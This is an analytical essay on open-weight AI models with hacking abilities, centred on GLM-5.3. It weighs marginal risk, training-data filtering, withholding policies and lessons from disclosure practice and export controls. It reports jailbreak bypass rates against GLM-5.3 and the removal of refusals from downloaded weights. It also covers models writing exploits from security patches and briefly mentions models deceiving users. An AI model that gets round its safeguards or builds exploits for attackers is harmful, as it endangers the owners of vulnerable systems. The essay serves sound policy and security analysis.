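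The open-weight models were much cheaper to use. At the developers' list prices, a full attempt on the network used 100 million tokens and cost about $85 with either Claude model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek's model got less far, but an attacker could run it about 70 times for the price of one attempt with a Claude model, which may make up for the difference. On short tasks that Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2 both always solved, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. The models' refusals did little to slow the testers.

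The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) reached a similar estimate in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), which places the model's hacking ability level with that of Opus 4.6. (Z.ai is the name Zhipu uses outside China.) Early reports had rated the model more highly. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) compared it with the newer Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. CAISI tested that comparison with ExploitBench, which gives a model 41 known flaws in the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript and asks it to turn them into working attacks, or exploits. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4%, Opus 4.8 scored 38.1% and GPT-5.5 scored 40.7%. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced in April and offered only to selected defenders, scored highest, at 57.2%.

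CAISI's tests of refusals show how hard it is to block hacking without also blocking security work. GLM-5.2 refused most of CAISI's 30 openly malicious requests, even when the testers used publicly known tricks. But it never refused to build an exploit in ten ExploitBench tasks, whose requests didn't sound criminal. A security engineer checking a company's own software would ask for much the same thing. GLM-5.2 also answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than American models did, though CAISI didn't check whether the answers were right. CAISI treats these results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model, since anyone who runs it can remove the refusals.

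AISI declined to predict how long the four-to-seven-month gap would last. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability AISI had ever recorded, and by July no open-weight model had matched them.

### The GLM-5.3 release

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in mid-August 2026. According to its model card, *GLM-5.3*, the new model uses the same base model as GLM-5.2, and every gain comes from post-training, the further training that turns a base model into a finished product. Z.ai published these scores for hacking:

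| Test | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | Claude Fable 5 / Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym (finding known flaws) | 77.2% | 84.5% | 83.8% | 83.6% |
| ExploitBench (building exploits) | 24.4% | 54.4% | 78.0% | 76.5% |
| ExploitGym (exploits built in six hours, out of 869 tasks) | 39 | 130 | 247 | 293 |

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share a column because Mythos 5 is a version of Fable 5 without its cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic offers Mythos 5 only to vetted organisations.

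GLM-5.3 had caught up at finding flaws but was still well behind at exploiting them. Even so, its ExploitBench score was close to the 57.2% that CAISI had measured for Mythos Preview. Z.ai and CAISI ran the test differently, but their scores for GLM-5.2 were only three points apart, so the comparison is reasonable. By this measure, Z.ai was about to let anyone download a model with an ability that Anthropic had reserved for selected defenders in April.

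Z.ai calls this ability "emergent" and says it developed faster than expected, but Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* reports that the company had GLM-5.3 practise hacking tasks in controlled environments, so the ability was hardly accidental. The size of the gain also points to a problem with testing models before release. People had been able to download GLM-5.2 since June, and further training of the same base model more than doubled the ExploitBench score. Another organisation with enough skill and computing power could train GLM-5.3 further in the same way, and a test before release would not measure what the model could do after that training.

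The company delayed releasing the weights for two weeks to test the model and strengthen its safeguards, and gave selected security partners access in the meantime. Baptista and Chen, reporting for Reuters, add that Z.ai planned to reserve the most sensitive hacking functions for verified users. But it could enforce that only on its own servers, and it admitted that it would have no control over how people modified or used the weights. Z.ai still presented the release as helpful to defenders, claiming that its models had found more than 2,400 security flaws, over 1,000 of them of critical or high severity. Defenders had some reason to agree, since Hugging Face had used GLM-5.2 to investigate a break-in after American models refused to help.

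OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, responded on 17 August that open-weight models with such skills would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, however, suggested from early tests of other open-weight models that the threat might be less serious than feared. Nathan Lambert, in Interconnects' *GLM-5.3*, found the model's scores astonishing for its size and argued that distillation was not the main explanation. If he is right, American companies can't slow such releases much by guarding their own models' outputs.

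Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3 in late August (noze, *GLM-5.3*). On 17 September CAISI ranked it as the most capable open-weight model for hacking, and on 29 September Anthropic published its own tests. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. The same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Fasano and colleagues concluded that the release significantly increased what malicious users could do, but acknowledged that it could also help defenders.

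Anthropic competes with Z.ai, and the comparison favours its own products. The bypass rates also matter less than the model's hacking ability, because better refusals would have stopped some people who use GLM-5.3 through a hosting company or don't know how to change a model, but not a skilled attacker with the weights. Other testers broadly support Anthropic on the model's hacking ability. Japan's AI Safety Institute reported on 30 October that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as capable as its predecessor at developing exploits, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). The security firm Irregular ran 13 simulated multi-stage attacks, and GLM-5.3 completed three of them at least once. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that this was Irregular's best result for an openly available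 model, though still behind the leading hosted ones. A model with these results is not yet a dependable hacker, but it can still help a human attacker.

### How much harm a release adds

Tests of ability don't show how much harm a release causes, because attackers already have other tools. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, argue that the right measure is marginal risk, the harm that a release adds beyond what people could already do. They reviewed earlier studies of several kinds of misuse, including hacking, and found that the research was not good enough to establish the marginal risk. They proposed six steps for doing better. For a model like GLM-5.3, the analysis might go as follows:

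1. *Identify the threat.* An analyst has to specify who might attack what. One possibility is a criminal gang of ordinary skill that uses the model to break into companies and demand ransoms. A foreign intelligence service would need a separate analysis, since it probably has good tools of its own.
2. *Establish the existing risk.* Gangs were breaking into companies long before they had AI, with stolen passwords and ready-made hacking tools. By 2026 they could also reach hosted models through fake or resold accounts.
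3. *Establish the existing defences.* Companies can install updates promptly, ask for a second proof of identity at login, watch their networks and keep backups. These measures work whether or not an AI model helped the attacker.
4. *Look for evidence of added harm.* In November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents. CyberScoop covered its account in *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). The attackers combined automated tools with either cheap open models or illicitly resold access to other models.
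5. *Ask how easily people can defend against the new risk.* Defenders can run the same model on their own software and find flaws before attackers do. They then have to fix the flaws and get everyone to install the fixes, which takes much longer than finding them.
6. *State the uncertainties and assumptions.* Most tests use networks with no active defenders, which exaggerates the danger. On the other hand, testers may not get the best out of a model, and later training can improve it.

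The timing of the rise in attacks fits the release of GLM-5.3, but the Centre's account doesn't establish that open-weight models caused it. Some attackers were using resold access, so at least part of the rise would have happened without any open release. The Centre also judged that the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than before, but not new in kind, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of those it had seen.

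Good security practice can prevent break-ins, but many organisations don't follow it, and a small clinic may have no security staff. When attacks become cheaper, criminals can profit from attacking targets that weren't worth the effort before. Releasing a model can therefore add harm even if it gives attackers no new technique.

The framework also has a weakness when developers apply it to successive releases, because each model may add little to what the last one made possible, and so pass the test, while the total risk grows. A developer can also point to a competitor's open model to argue that releasing its own will make no difference. An analyst can guard against this by comparing a new model with what people could do a year or two earlier, as well as with last month's release.

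### Removing hazardous knowledge before release

If people can strip out refusals, a developer could instead keep the model from learning the dangerous material. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Deep Ignorance*. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch after filtering out biology documents that could help someone make a weapon. They used a quick keyword search to flag suspicious documents, then a classifier to select which ones to remove.

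The filtered models did poorly on questions about the removed material but as well as before on unrelated subjects. O'Brien and colleagues then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning them on up to 300 million tokens of relevant text. The filtered models resisted this more than ten times as well as models with safeguards added after the main training. This makes sense because a model trained to refuse still has the knowledge in its weights, whereas a filtered model has to learn the subject almost from scratch.

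Filtering gives only limited protection. The filtered models could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt, for example through a search tool, so a person who first found the right documents could get some help. The models were also small. O'Brien and colleagues did not show that filtering works as well on a model with hundreds of times as many parameters, which might piece together the missing facts from related science.

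Hacking skills are harder to remove by filtering training data than biology knowledge. Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, and its score on a hacking test fell from 90.5% to 81%, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). The previous model had scored 33%, so the removal erased only about a sixth of the gain the new model would otherwise have made.

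One likely reason is that hacking draws on the same skills as programming. A model that can read a large program, spot a mistake in how it handles memory and write code to test the mistake can already do most of the work of writing an exploit. Moonshot could probably have lowered the score further only by making the model worse at programming, which many of its customers pay for. The instructions for growing a dangerous virus are more specialised, so a developer can leave them out without making the model much worse at other tasks.

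### Testing every capable model

Around the time of the open-weights letter of July 2026, some people accused Anthropic of wanting to ban open models to protect its business. Dario Amodei replied, in a statement Anthropic published at the end of the month, that the company had never called for such a ban. He described open-weight models without dangerous capabilities as a public good.

Amodei has two main fears. The greater one is that authoritarian governments will build the most powerful AI and use it for military domination or to repress their own people. He argues that this danger doesn't depend on whether the model has open weights, and that the most dangerous model may be one that a government trains in secret. His second fear is that people will use powerful models for cyberattacks or biological attacks, or that the models will behave in ways nobody intended. He thinks open weights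 may carry more risk of this kind, because developers can't monitor or recall them. But banning American businesses from using Chinese open models would not help, since criminals and terrorists are unlikely to be American businesses or to obey the law.

To address the second fear, Amodei wants governments to require safety testing of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, before release. He would exempt weaker models, such as those from start-ups and universities. The tests would cover hacking, biology and the model's own tendency to misbehave. The results would provide evidence, in place of assumptions, about whether open models pose a greater risk and whether developers can reduce it. He names one possible remedy, training models in modules, which Anthropic and AE Studio have researched. He admits that testing would work only if it were global, which would require the Chinese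 government to take part. He also supports controls on chips and action against large-scale distillation.

Biology is Amodei's main example of why openness might not favour defenders. He worries that a sufficiently capable model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a pandemic weapon using widely available materials. Developing, manufacturing and distributing a vaccine would take years even in the best case, he argues, citing Operation Warp Speed, the American programme to speed up COVID-19 vaccines. The letter's signatories expect broad access to make everyone safer because more people will find and fix problems. That may be true of software, where a maker can send out a repair within hours, but giving defenders the same model would not help them much if their slowest step is running clinical trials or building factories.

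The example is plausible, but Amodei offers it as a worry about future models and gives no evidence that a current one could do this. That fits his demand for tests, though he is less clear about what should happen when a model fails one. The developer of a hosted model could improve its filters and monitor its use more closely. For an open-weight model, a serious tester would have to assume that users will remove the refusals, so the developer would have few ways to pass other than making the model less capable or removing knowledge from it. Requiring the same tests for everyone could therefore keep the most capable open models off the market, even without a ban on open models. Supporters of open weights have reason to ask where the threshold would lie and who would set it.

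### When withholding a model helps

A test can show that a model is dangerous, but whether withholding it would do any good depends on who can get something similar elsewhere, and how soon. Commey models this mathematically with three groups. Sophisticated attackers, such as intelligence services and organised criminals, can steal weights, distil a hosted model, buy access through intermediaries or use a model released abroad. Opportunistic attackers mostly use whatever is cheap and public. Defenders include software maintainers and organisations that have to protect themselves, many of which are short of money.

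In Commey's model, sophisticated attackers and defenders who can't have the withheld model each find an adequate substitute after a random length of time. Each group has a constant rate of success, so the average wait in years is 1 divided by the rate. The main result is simple: withholding gives sophisticated attackers an advantage over defenders if, and only if, the attackers find substitutes faster. The reason is that a group gains from a release only if it would otherwise still have been waiting:

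capability added by release = usefulness of the model to the group × chance that the group still has no substitute

If substitutes become available at a constant rate, the chance of still lacking one is e^(−rate × years). Commey's illustrative rates are 0.95 a year for sophisticated attackers and 0.70 for defenders, so the average wait for a substitute is about 13 months for attackers and 17 for defenders. After one year, 39% of the attackers and 50% of the defenders would still lack a substitute. If the model is equally useful to both groups, an open release adds more for defenders than for attackers.

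Other assumptions reverse this result. If attackers find substitutes at a rate of 0.2 a year and defenders at 1.5, release helps attackers 3.7 times as much as defenders. The model may also be more useful for attack than for defence, as Amodei fears in biology. Opportunistic attackers may have almost no chance of finding a substitute, so they would get nearly the full benefit of a release. Withholding the model can therefore prevent much petty crime even when it does nothing to stop a foreign intelligence service.

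Commey compares four policies: permanent control, early access for defenders followed by public release, open weights with safeguards, and open weights with minimal restrictions. He scores each on the benefits of access, the harm from misuse, and a one-time penalty for releases that nobody can undo. With his illustrative numbers, early access for defenders scores slightly higher than open weights with safeguards. Across 2,048 other combinations of values, open weights with safeguards scored best in 44%, early access for defenders in 31%, permanent control in 18%, and open weights with minimal restrictions in 7%.

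These percentages depend heavily on which values Commey considered plausible, so they are not the chances that each policy is right. Permanent control was best in 32% of cases when he widened the ranges and in only 8% when he narrowed them. His model also makes important simplifications. It assumes that a group has either an adequate substitute or none, whereas a real attacker might have an AI model that finds flaws well but exploits them badly. It also treats each group's search as independent, although one foreign release could supply everyone on the same day, as GLM-5.3 did.

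The measured gap in hacking ability indicates roughly how much time withholding a model's weights can give defenders. Suppose a developer lets selected defenders use a new hosted model, and an equally capable open-weight model appears four months later, at the short end of AISI's range. If the defenders need six months to repair the flaws that the new model finds, and they work at a steady pace, they would have fixed two thirds of them by the time attackers caught up. If the developer had released the weights immediately, attackers would have had the model before defenders had fixed any of the flaws.

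Averages make this look safer than it is, because either side can be early or late. Commey gives a formula for the chance that defenders finish before attackers find a substitute. When the developer has no plan to publish the weights itself, the formula reduces to:

chance that defenders finish first = defenders' rate ÷ (defenders' rate + attackers' rate)

An average repair time of six months is a rate of 2 a year, and an average lead of four months is a rate of 3 a year. The chance that the repair is finished before the lead runs out is 2 ÷ (2 + 3), or 40%. Cutting the repair time to three months would raise it to 57%, as would doubling the lead to eight months.

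## What computer security publishes and what it restricts

Security engineers have raced attackers to repair flaws for decades, and both sides of the debate over open-weight models cite their practices. Supporters of open release point out that these engineers publish the designs of their best systems, while opponents point out that they also keep passwords secret and withhold the details of a flaw until it is fixed. Both descriptions are accurate, so whether the analogy supports open release depends largely on whether a model's weights are more like a design, a password or the details of an unfixed flaw.

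### Open designs and secret keys

In 1883 the Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. The American mathematician Claude Shannon later shortened this to "the enemy knows the system". A cipher's design is hard to keep secret because many people have to know it to build and repair the machines, and the enemy may capture one. If security depends on a secret design and the design leaks, the owner has to replace every machine, whereas a leaked key can be changed in moments.

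A cipher can rely on its key alone for secrecy because there are so many possible keys. A 128-bit key is a string of 128 ones and zeros, so there are 2^128 (about 3.4 × 10^38) possible keys. A machine that tried a trillion keys a second would need more than 10 billion billion years to try them all. Publishing the design doesn't shorten this search unless the design has a flaw, and publication lets cryptographers look for flaws. When the US government wanted a new standard cipher in the late 1990s, it let cryptographers around the world attack 15 candidates for about two years before it chose one. The winner, AES, now protects much of the world's web traffic.

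Kerckhoffs's principle, a caution against relying on secrecy, does not clearly support publishing model weights, because it assumes a small secret that the owner can replace, making the old one useless. If someone steals a model's weights, the developer can train a new model, but the stolen copy still works as well as before.

The principle fits model safeguards better. A developer should assume that attackers will learn how its filters work, and a filter that fails as soon as someone posts a trick online gives little protection. But a filter is a statistical model that makes mistakes, and people can search for those mistakes. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) gives the example of Grover, a model from the University of Washington that could both write and detect fake news articles. When its creators threw away the articles the detector caught,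 the remaining ones were harder to detect, unless the detector was trained on many of them. An attacker with a copy of a filter can practise against it in private in much the same way. Developers therefore have some reason to keep their filters secret, although a cryptographer would consider the need for such secrecy a bad sign in a cipher.

### Whether many readers find more bugs

Open-source programmers also claim that "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow", as the writer Eric Raymond put it. He meant that with enough testers and programmers, someone will quickly understand almost any problem and someone will see how to fix it. The software engineer Robert Glass called this a fallacy, arguing that little evidence supported it and that studies of code review showed sharply diminishing returns after the first few reviewers.

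A flaw called Heartbleed is the usual counterexample. OpenSSL is free software that a large share of websites use to encrypt their traffic. A version released in March 2012 included a feature that let one computer check whether another was still connected. The first computer sent a short message along with its length, and the second sent the message back. OpenSSL didn't check whether the stated length matched the message. An attacker could send one word, claim that it was about 64,000 characters long, and receive whatever came next in the server's memory, which sometimes included passwords and private keys.

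The faulty code was public for two years before a Google engineer and a Finnish security company independently found the problem. Anyone could read the code, but hardly anyone was paid to. At the time, OpenSSL received about $2,000 a year in donations. Within weeks of the announcement, the Linux Foundation set up a fund for projects like OpenSSL and agreed to pay for two full-time OpenSSL developers.

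AI models can now do some of this reading. According to The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes*, a team used an AI scan lasting about an hour to find Copy Fail, a flaw in the core of the Linux operating system. A 732-byte script could use it to take full control of nearly every version of Linux since 2017. The flaw had survived for about nine years in some of the most closely studied code in the world. Public code made the scan possible, but Iranian attackers were using the flaw within days of the team publishing it in April 2026.

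Reading a model's weights is much harder than reading a program. A programmer can find the missing check in OpenSSL and add it, but nobody can scan billions of numbers for a mistake in the same way. Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2024), in *Open-Access AI*, argue that outsiders can find an open-weight model's bad behaviour but often can't trace its cause without the training data. They mention models' frequent use of the word "delve", which may come from Nigerian English in the training text, though outsiders can't confirm this.

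Outsiders also can't contribute repairs to an open-weight model as they do to software. Intel and AMD regularly send changes to Linux so that it works well on their chips, and the project merges them for everyone. People who improve an open-weight model can fine-tune and share their own copy, but they may have to repeat the work when the developer releases a new version. Fine-tuning can still correct a lot of behaviour without anyone knowing the cause, so this criticism applies more to claims about deep repairs than to the everyday usefulness of open weights.

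### How coordinated disclosure works

Researchers who find a software flaw have to decide whom to tell. In 1993 some researchers dissatisfied with CERT, an American centre that handled reports of flaws, started a mailing list called Bugtraq. It published flaws whether or not the software's maker had responded. This put pressure on makers, but criminals could read the list too. Coordinated disclosure is a compromise in which the finder tells the maker privately, then publishes after a fix or a deadline.

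Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, gives makers 90 days to fix the flaws it reports. According to its *Reporting Transparency*, the team reported several flaws to Apple on 30 October 2026, including one in macOS with a deadline of 28 January 2027.

The process starts with the report, which should explain the flaw well enough for Apple to reproduce it. Apple checks that the flaw is real and decides how urgent it is. If a finder can't reach a maker, or if many companies use the same faulty component, a coordinator can step in. CERT/CC often plays this role, which it describes in *The CERT Guide to CVD in a Nutshell*.

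During the private period, only the people working on the fix are supposed to know the details. CERT/CC warns that leaks become more likely as more people are involved and as the period gets longer. Since July 2025, Project Zero has announced that a report exists within about a week of sending it to the product's maker. The announcement names the maker, product and deadline without describing the flaw. Willis (2025) explains that companies often build products from other companies' components and can be slow to pass on a fix.

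Apple then writes a fix, tests it and sends it to users. If it does so before the deadline, Project Zero gives people 30 days to install the update before publishing the technical details (Schneier on Security, *Google Project Zero Changes Its Disclosure Policy*, 2025). If Apple misses the deadline, Project Zero publishes the details anyway. Without that threat, a maker could leave a flaw unrepaired for years while its users knew nothing about it. But publication doesn't end the danger, because a flaw is fixed for users only when they install the update, as Willis points out.

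Coordinated disclosure needs a known maker that can repair the flaw, users who install the repair, and researchers who aren't afraid to come forward. CPO Magazine's *CISA and NSA Release “Best Practices” Guidance for Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Programs* reports that American, Japanese and Dutch agencies advise companies to promise good-faith researchers that they won't face legal action under hacking laws. Many companies still don't offer a clear way to report a flaw.

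The private period is useful only if attackers don't find the flaw in the meantime, and AI has made it more likely that they will. According to The Decoder, security analyst Himanshu Anand reported a serious flaw in an online shop in April 2026 and learned that he was the eleventh person to do so in six weeks. In another case, he compared the code of React, a popular tool for building websites, before and after a security update. The difference showed where the flaw had been, and with a language model's help he built a working exploit in 30 minutes, which used to take experienced engineers days. Users who wait a month to install updates are therefore much more exposed than they were.

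Shortly after Copy Fail, the researcher Hyunwoo Kim found a related flaw in Linux and arranged to give the companies that distribute Linux five days to prepare. The flaw became public within hours, before any of them had an update ready, and Microsoft confirmed attacks within a day. The Decoder attributes the leak to other people who had found the same kind of flaw. *AI is Breaking Two Vulnerability Cultures* (2026) reports instead that Kim had publicly posted the fix on its own, as Linux developers often do, and someone worked out what it was for.

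Some maintainers of open-source software now doubt that keeping flaws secret is worthwhile. In *Re: Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, Coopersmith (2026) quotes one of them, Jeremy Stanley, who is tempted to assume that others can easily find any flaw that a language model helped to discover. Coopersmith says that maintainers of Linux and of several internet address servers seem to agree. Anand still wants researchers to report flaws privately, but with shorter deadlines and immediate repairs.

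### When the hazard is a model's ability

OpenAI called its staged release of GPT-2 in 2019 "an experiment in responsible disclosure", using an older name for coordinated disclosure. Two master's students at Brown University reproduced the model to show that delay was futile. One of them, Aaron Gokaslan, told Shevlane and Dafoe that disclosure delays in software were often only about a month, while OpenAI had waited several months. But delays in software give the maker time to repair the flaw, and no repair was coming that would stop people writing convincing fake news.

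Coordinated disclosure fits some problems with AI models better than others:

| Part of the process | Flaw in a program | Trick that gets past a hosted model's safeguards | Hacking ability of an open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives the report | The maker | The developer | The developer, but it can change only future versions |
| What a repair involves | Changing the code | Improving filters or training | Removing the ability, or repairing all the software the model can attack |
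| Who installs it | Each user, often automatically | The developer, for everyone at once | The owners of that software; attackers keep the old model |
| What publication adds | Pressure on the maker and a warning to users | Pressure on the developer and a warning to other developers | A tool for defenders and attackers alike |

A trick against a hosted model fits the disclosure process easily, and is in one respect easier to handle than an ordinary flaw because users don't have to install a fix. A model's hacking ability fits the process badly, because the model is working as its developer intended and the repairs have to be made in thousands of other products, many owned by people who have never heard of the model.

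Supporters of open release can reply that a model with hacking skills still works by exploiting particular flaws, which the software's maker can repair and users can fix by installing the update. Defenders can therefore run the model, report the flaws it finds and rely on the existing process to get them fixed. This is a good answer when maintainers have enough time, but it is weaker when the model finds flaws faster than they can repair them, or when the vulnerable machine is an old hospital scanner whose maker no longer updates it. The answer fails almost completely for biology, because no manufacturer can issue updates for the human body.

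### Encryption under export control

Governments have also tried to restrict security knowledge by law. For much of the Cold War and into the 1990s, the United States classed encryption software as a munition, so exporting it required a government licence. Officials feared that foreign armies, terrorists and drug smugglers would use it to hide their messages from American intelligence.

To comply, Netscape made two versions of its web browser. The American version typically encrypted data with 128-bit keys, and the international version used 40-bit keys. There are only about 1.1 trillion possible 40-bit keys, so the imaginary machine that needed more than 10 billion billion years to try every 128-bit key could try them all in about a second. Computers of the time were much slower, but 40-bit keys were weak even then. The American version was so inconvenient to get that most people ended up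 with the international one, even in the United States.

US export controls kept strong encryption out of many ordinary products for several years, which presumably made spying easier. But they did little to stop determined people. Phil Zimmermann's PGP, a free program for encrypting e-mail, spread over the internet from 1991 despite a criminal investigation of Zimmermann, and foreign companies sold encryption too. Most of the burden fell on American companies, researchers and people who wanted to protect their credit card numbers. Some of the damage outlasted the policy. In 2015, researchers showed that attackers could trick many browsers and websites into using the weak keys once allowed for export, which their software still supported.

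Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, wrote an encryption program called Snuffle whose source code filled fewer than four printed pages. The State Department told him he needed an export licence to publish the code, instructions in plain English or a scientific paper about it, though it later dropped this requirement for the paper. Bernstein sued in 1995 and won in a district court. In May 1999 the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit ruled for him by two judges to one in *Bernstein v. USDOJ*.

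The two judges reasoned that cryptographers use source code to express ideas, much as mathematicians use equations, so the constitutional protection of free speech applied. They objected that officials could refuse a licence on vague grounds of national security or foreign policy, that cases referred to the president could wait indefinitely, and that no court could review a refusal. They didn't rule out every possible licence. The dissenting judge thought exporting source code was more like conduct than speech, because most people want encryption code for what it does and have no interest in reading it.

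The ruling carries less legal weight than its fame suggests. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*, the court withdrew the opinion so that a larger group of judges could rehear the case, and the government loosened its rules before they did. Bernstein continued the case but lost in 2003 because the judge found that he had no standing to sue. Another appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* in April 2000 that the First Amendment protects source code. By then, people could publish encryption source code if they notified the government.

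Opponents of open release can argue that weights are less like Snuffle's source code than like object code, the version of a program that a computer runs directly, since nobody writes weights by hand or reads them to learn an idea. The Ninth Circuit judges stressed that people write source code for other people to read, and they gave no opinion on object code. Supporters can answer that researchers publish weights so that others can check their results, and that the judges rejected the idea that speech loses protection merely because it also makes a computer do something. A licensing law for models would be more likely to survive a legal challenge if it had clear criteria, firm deadlines and a right of appeal.

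Model weights would also be easier to control than Bernstein's encryption program, Snuffle, at least before release. Anyone could have typed out Snuffle's four pages, but only a few companies can afford to train a leading model, and a government can watch them. Once the weights are online, the government faces much the same problem as it did with PGP, because it can't recall the copies.

### The Wassenaar rule on intrusion software

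The Wassenaar Arrangement is a voluntary agreement among about 40 countries on export controls for weapons and dual-use goods, which have both beneficial and harmful uses. Each member writes the agreed controls into its own law. In December 2013 the members added controls related to "intrusion software", which avoids detection or defeats a device's protections to take data or run an outsider's instructions. They were responding to companies that sold spyware to repressive governments.

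The controls covered products for creating, operating or delivering intrusion software, and the technical knowledge needed to develop it. They also covered the work of people who defend computers. A researcher who reports a flaw often includes a working exploit to prove the flaw is real, and that exploit may defeat a device's protections. Sending the exploit to a manufacturer or colleague in another country could require an export licence.

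When the US Commerce Department proposed its own version of the rule in May 2015, it received more than 200 comments, most of them critical. Researchers feared having to wait for a licence while criminals exploited a flaw. That year, HP withdrew from a phone-hacking contest in Tokyo because of the legal difficulties. The Commerce Department abandoned its draft, and the United States asked the other members to change the agreed text. In December 2017, the members exempted technical knowledge that people share to disclose flaws or respond to attacks, and narrowed the wording on software. The United States did not put its own rules into force until 2022.

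The controls let governments block some spyware sales. Italy, for instance, revoked the general export licence of the spyware company Hacking Team in 2016. But spyware companies could operate from countries outside the agreement, and members could still approve sales that human rights groups opposed. Before the 2017 amendment, the rule was especially hard on independent researchers and small firms, who had no export lawyers to tell them what was legal.

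The amendment to the Wassenaar controls based its exemption on purpose, because the software's functions alone couldn't distinguish a spyware seller from someone reporting a flaw. A similar exemption could work for AI when a developer sends a model to a known research group. It can't work in the same way for a public download, since the developer doesn't know who the recipients are or what they want the model for. The controls generally exclude software that is already free and publicly available, so they didn't cover many free hacking tools.

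### Hacking tools that anyone can use

In a penetration test, a company pays people to attack its systems and report how they got in. Many testers use Metasploit, a free toolkit available since 2003 that contains a large library of exploits. A tester or a criminal can use it by choosing a known flaw, entering the target's address and selecting what should happen after the break-in.

Security professionals mostly accept the publication of exploits in toolkits like Metasploit because the exploits generally target flaws that makers have already fixed. A company can use Metasploit to check whether its own machines have the fixes, and each exploit stops working on a machine once the fix is installed. Organisations that update slowly bear most of the risk, because the toolkit lets a fairly unskilled attacker break into a machine that might otherwise have been safe for a while.

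The sellers of Cobalt Strike, a more specialised tool that imitates an intruder already inside a network, have tried to restrict it to approved customers, but criminals, including ransomware gangs, used pirated copies. Persistent enforcement has since reduced this misuse. In 2023 the tool's owner, Fortra, joined Microsoft and a health-sector security group in obtaining an American court order to disrupt the servers running the pirated copies. A police operation took down nearly 600 internet addresses in 2024. Fortra reported in 2025 that the number of unauthorised copies in use had fallen by 80% in two years.

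That enforcement worked because pirated copies of Cobalt Strike communicate with servers that investigators can find on the internet. An open-weight model can run on a criminal's own machines without giving such a clear signal. Models also stay useful for longer than a fixed set of exploits. Someone has to write a new Metasploit module for each new flaw, but a model like GLM-5.3 can sometimes write an exploit for a flaw discovered after the model's release. Installing an update protects against that exploit, but the attacker can still use the model to try to write others.

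### Why publication helps defenders more in some fields

Shevlane and Dafoe compare what a publication adds for attackers and for defenders. For both groups, it matters whether they would have obtained the knowledge anyway and whether they can use it. For defenders, it also matters whether a good defence exists and how easily it can reach everyone who needs it. Publication makes the most difference to people who are skilled enough to use the knowledge but not to discover it. Publishing a model's weights widens this group, because the weights are especially valuable to people who couldn't afford to train the model.

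Software does well on these criteria. Makers can often write a fix for a flaw within weeks, the fix usually solves the problem completely, and many devices install it automatically. Attackers are also fairly likely to find the flaw themselves, so keeping it secret doesn't delay them much.

Flaws in physical locks are harder to fix than flaws in software. In 2003 a researcher published a method for working out a building's master key from one of its ordinary keys. The only simple and complete remedy was to stop using master keys, which are useful, and that would have meant changing the locks in each building by hand. Locksmiths called the researcher irresponsible, but he came from computer security, where publication was normal. Biological vulnerabilities can be even harder to fix, since decades of research have produced no vaccine against HIV.

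Shevlane and Dafoe thought AI looked more like these slower fields. They gave the example of criminals who used a synthetic voice to impersonate a company's chief executive on the telephone, exploiting the fact that people recognise each other by voice, which no software update can change. They tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would harm security in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing does in computer security.

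The 2020 paper discusses AI research in general, mainly fake text and voices. Hacking has since become the clearest danger from open-weight models, and it attacks software, where repairs are quickest. By the paper's criteria, the case for releasing a model with hacking skills is therefore stronger than for one that could help make a biological virus. But the paper describes publishing software flaws as reasonable "at least after the vendor has been given time to prepare a patch". Releasing a powerful hacking model can put many undiscovered flaws within attackers' reach at once, before the makers of the vulnerable software have had time to prepare patches.

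Shevlane and Dafoe also reject the excuse that someone else will soon publish the same thing. They want researchers to ask what decision they would like the whole field to make. This avoids judging each release by its marginal risk, which makes it look harmless because the last one was almost as dangerous. A supporter of open weights could reply that a rule for the whole field protects people only if the whole field follows it. Z.ai, for example, published GLM-5.3 regardless of what American developers thought.

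### Transparency and misuse

The letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* argues that open-source software has shown "that transparency can be more secure than obscurity", and that AI safety may likewise depend on letting more people test models. The Linux Foundation's *Open Models and Open Weights Are Foundational to Secure AI* makes a slightly stronger claim, that transparency has "repeatedly proven more secure". This is reasonable for software, though the Heartbleed bug showed that publishing code doesn't guarantee anyone will check it.

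The claim also has some force for hidden defects in a model, such as a bias or a tendency to deceive users. People who have the weights can run tests that a hosting company might not allow. The letter rightly says that closed models can fail in ways outsiders can't detect. Nobel and colleagues agree that open models attract testers from all over the world, but note that some defects are hard to explain or repair because the training data is missing.

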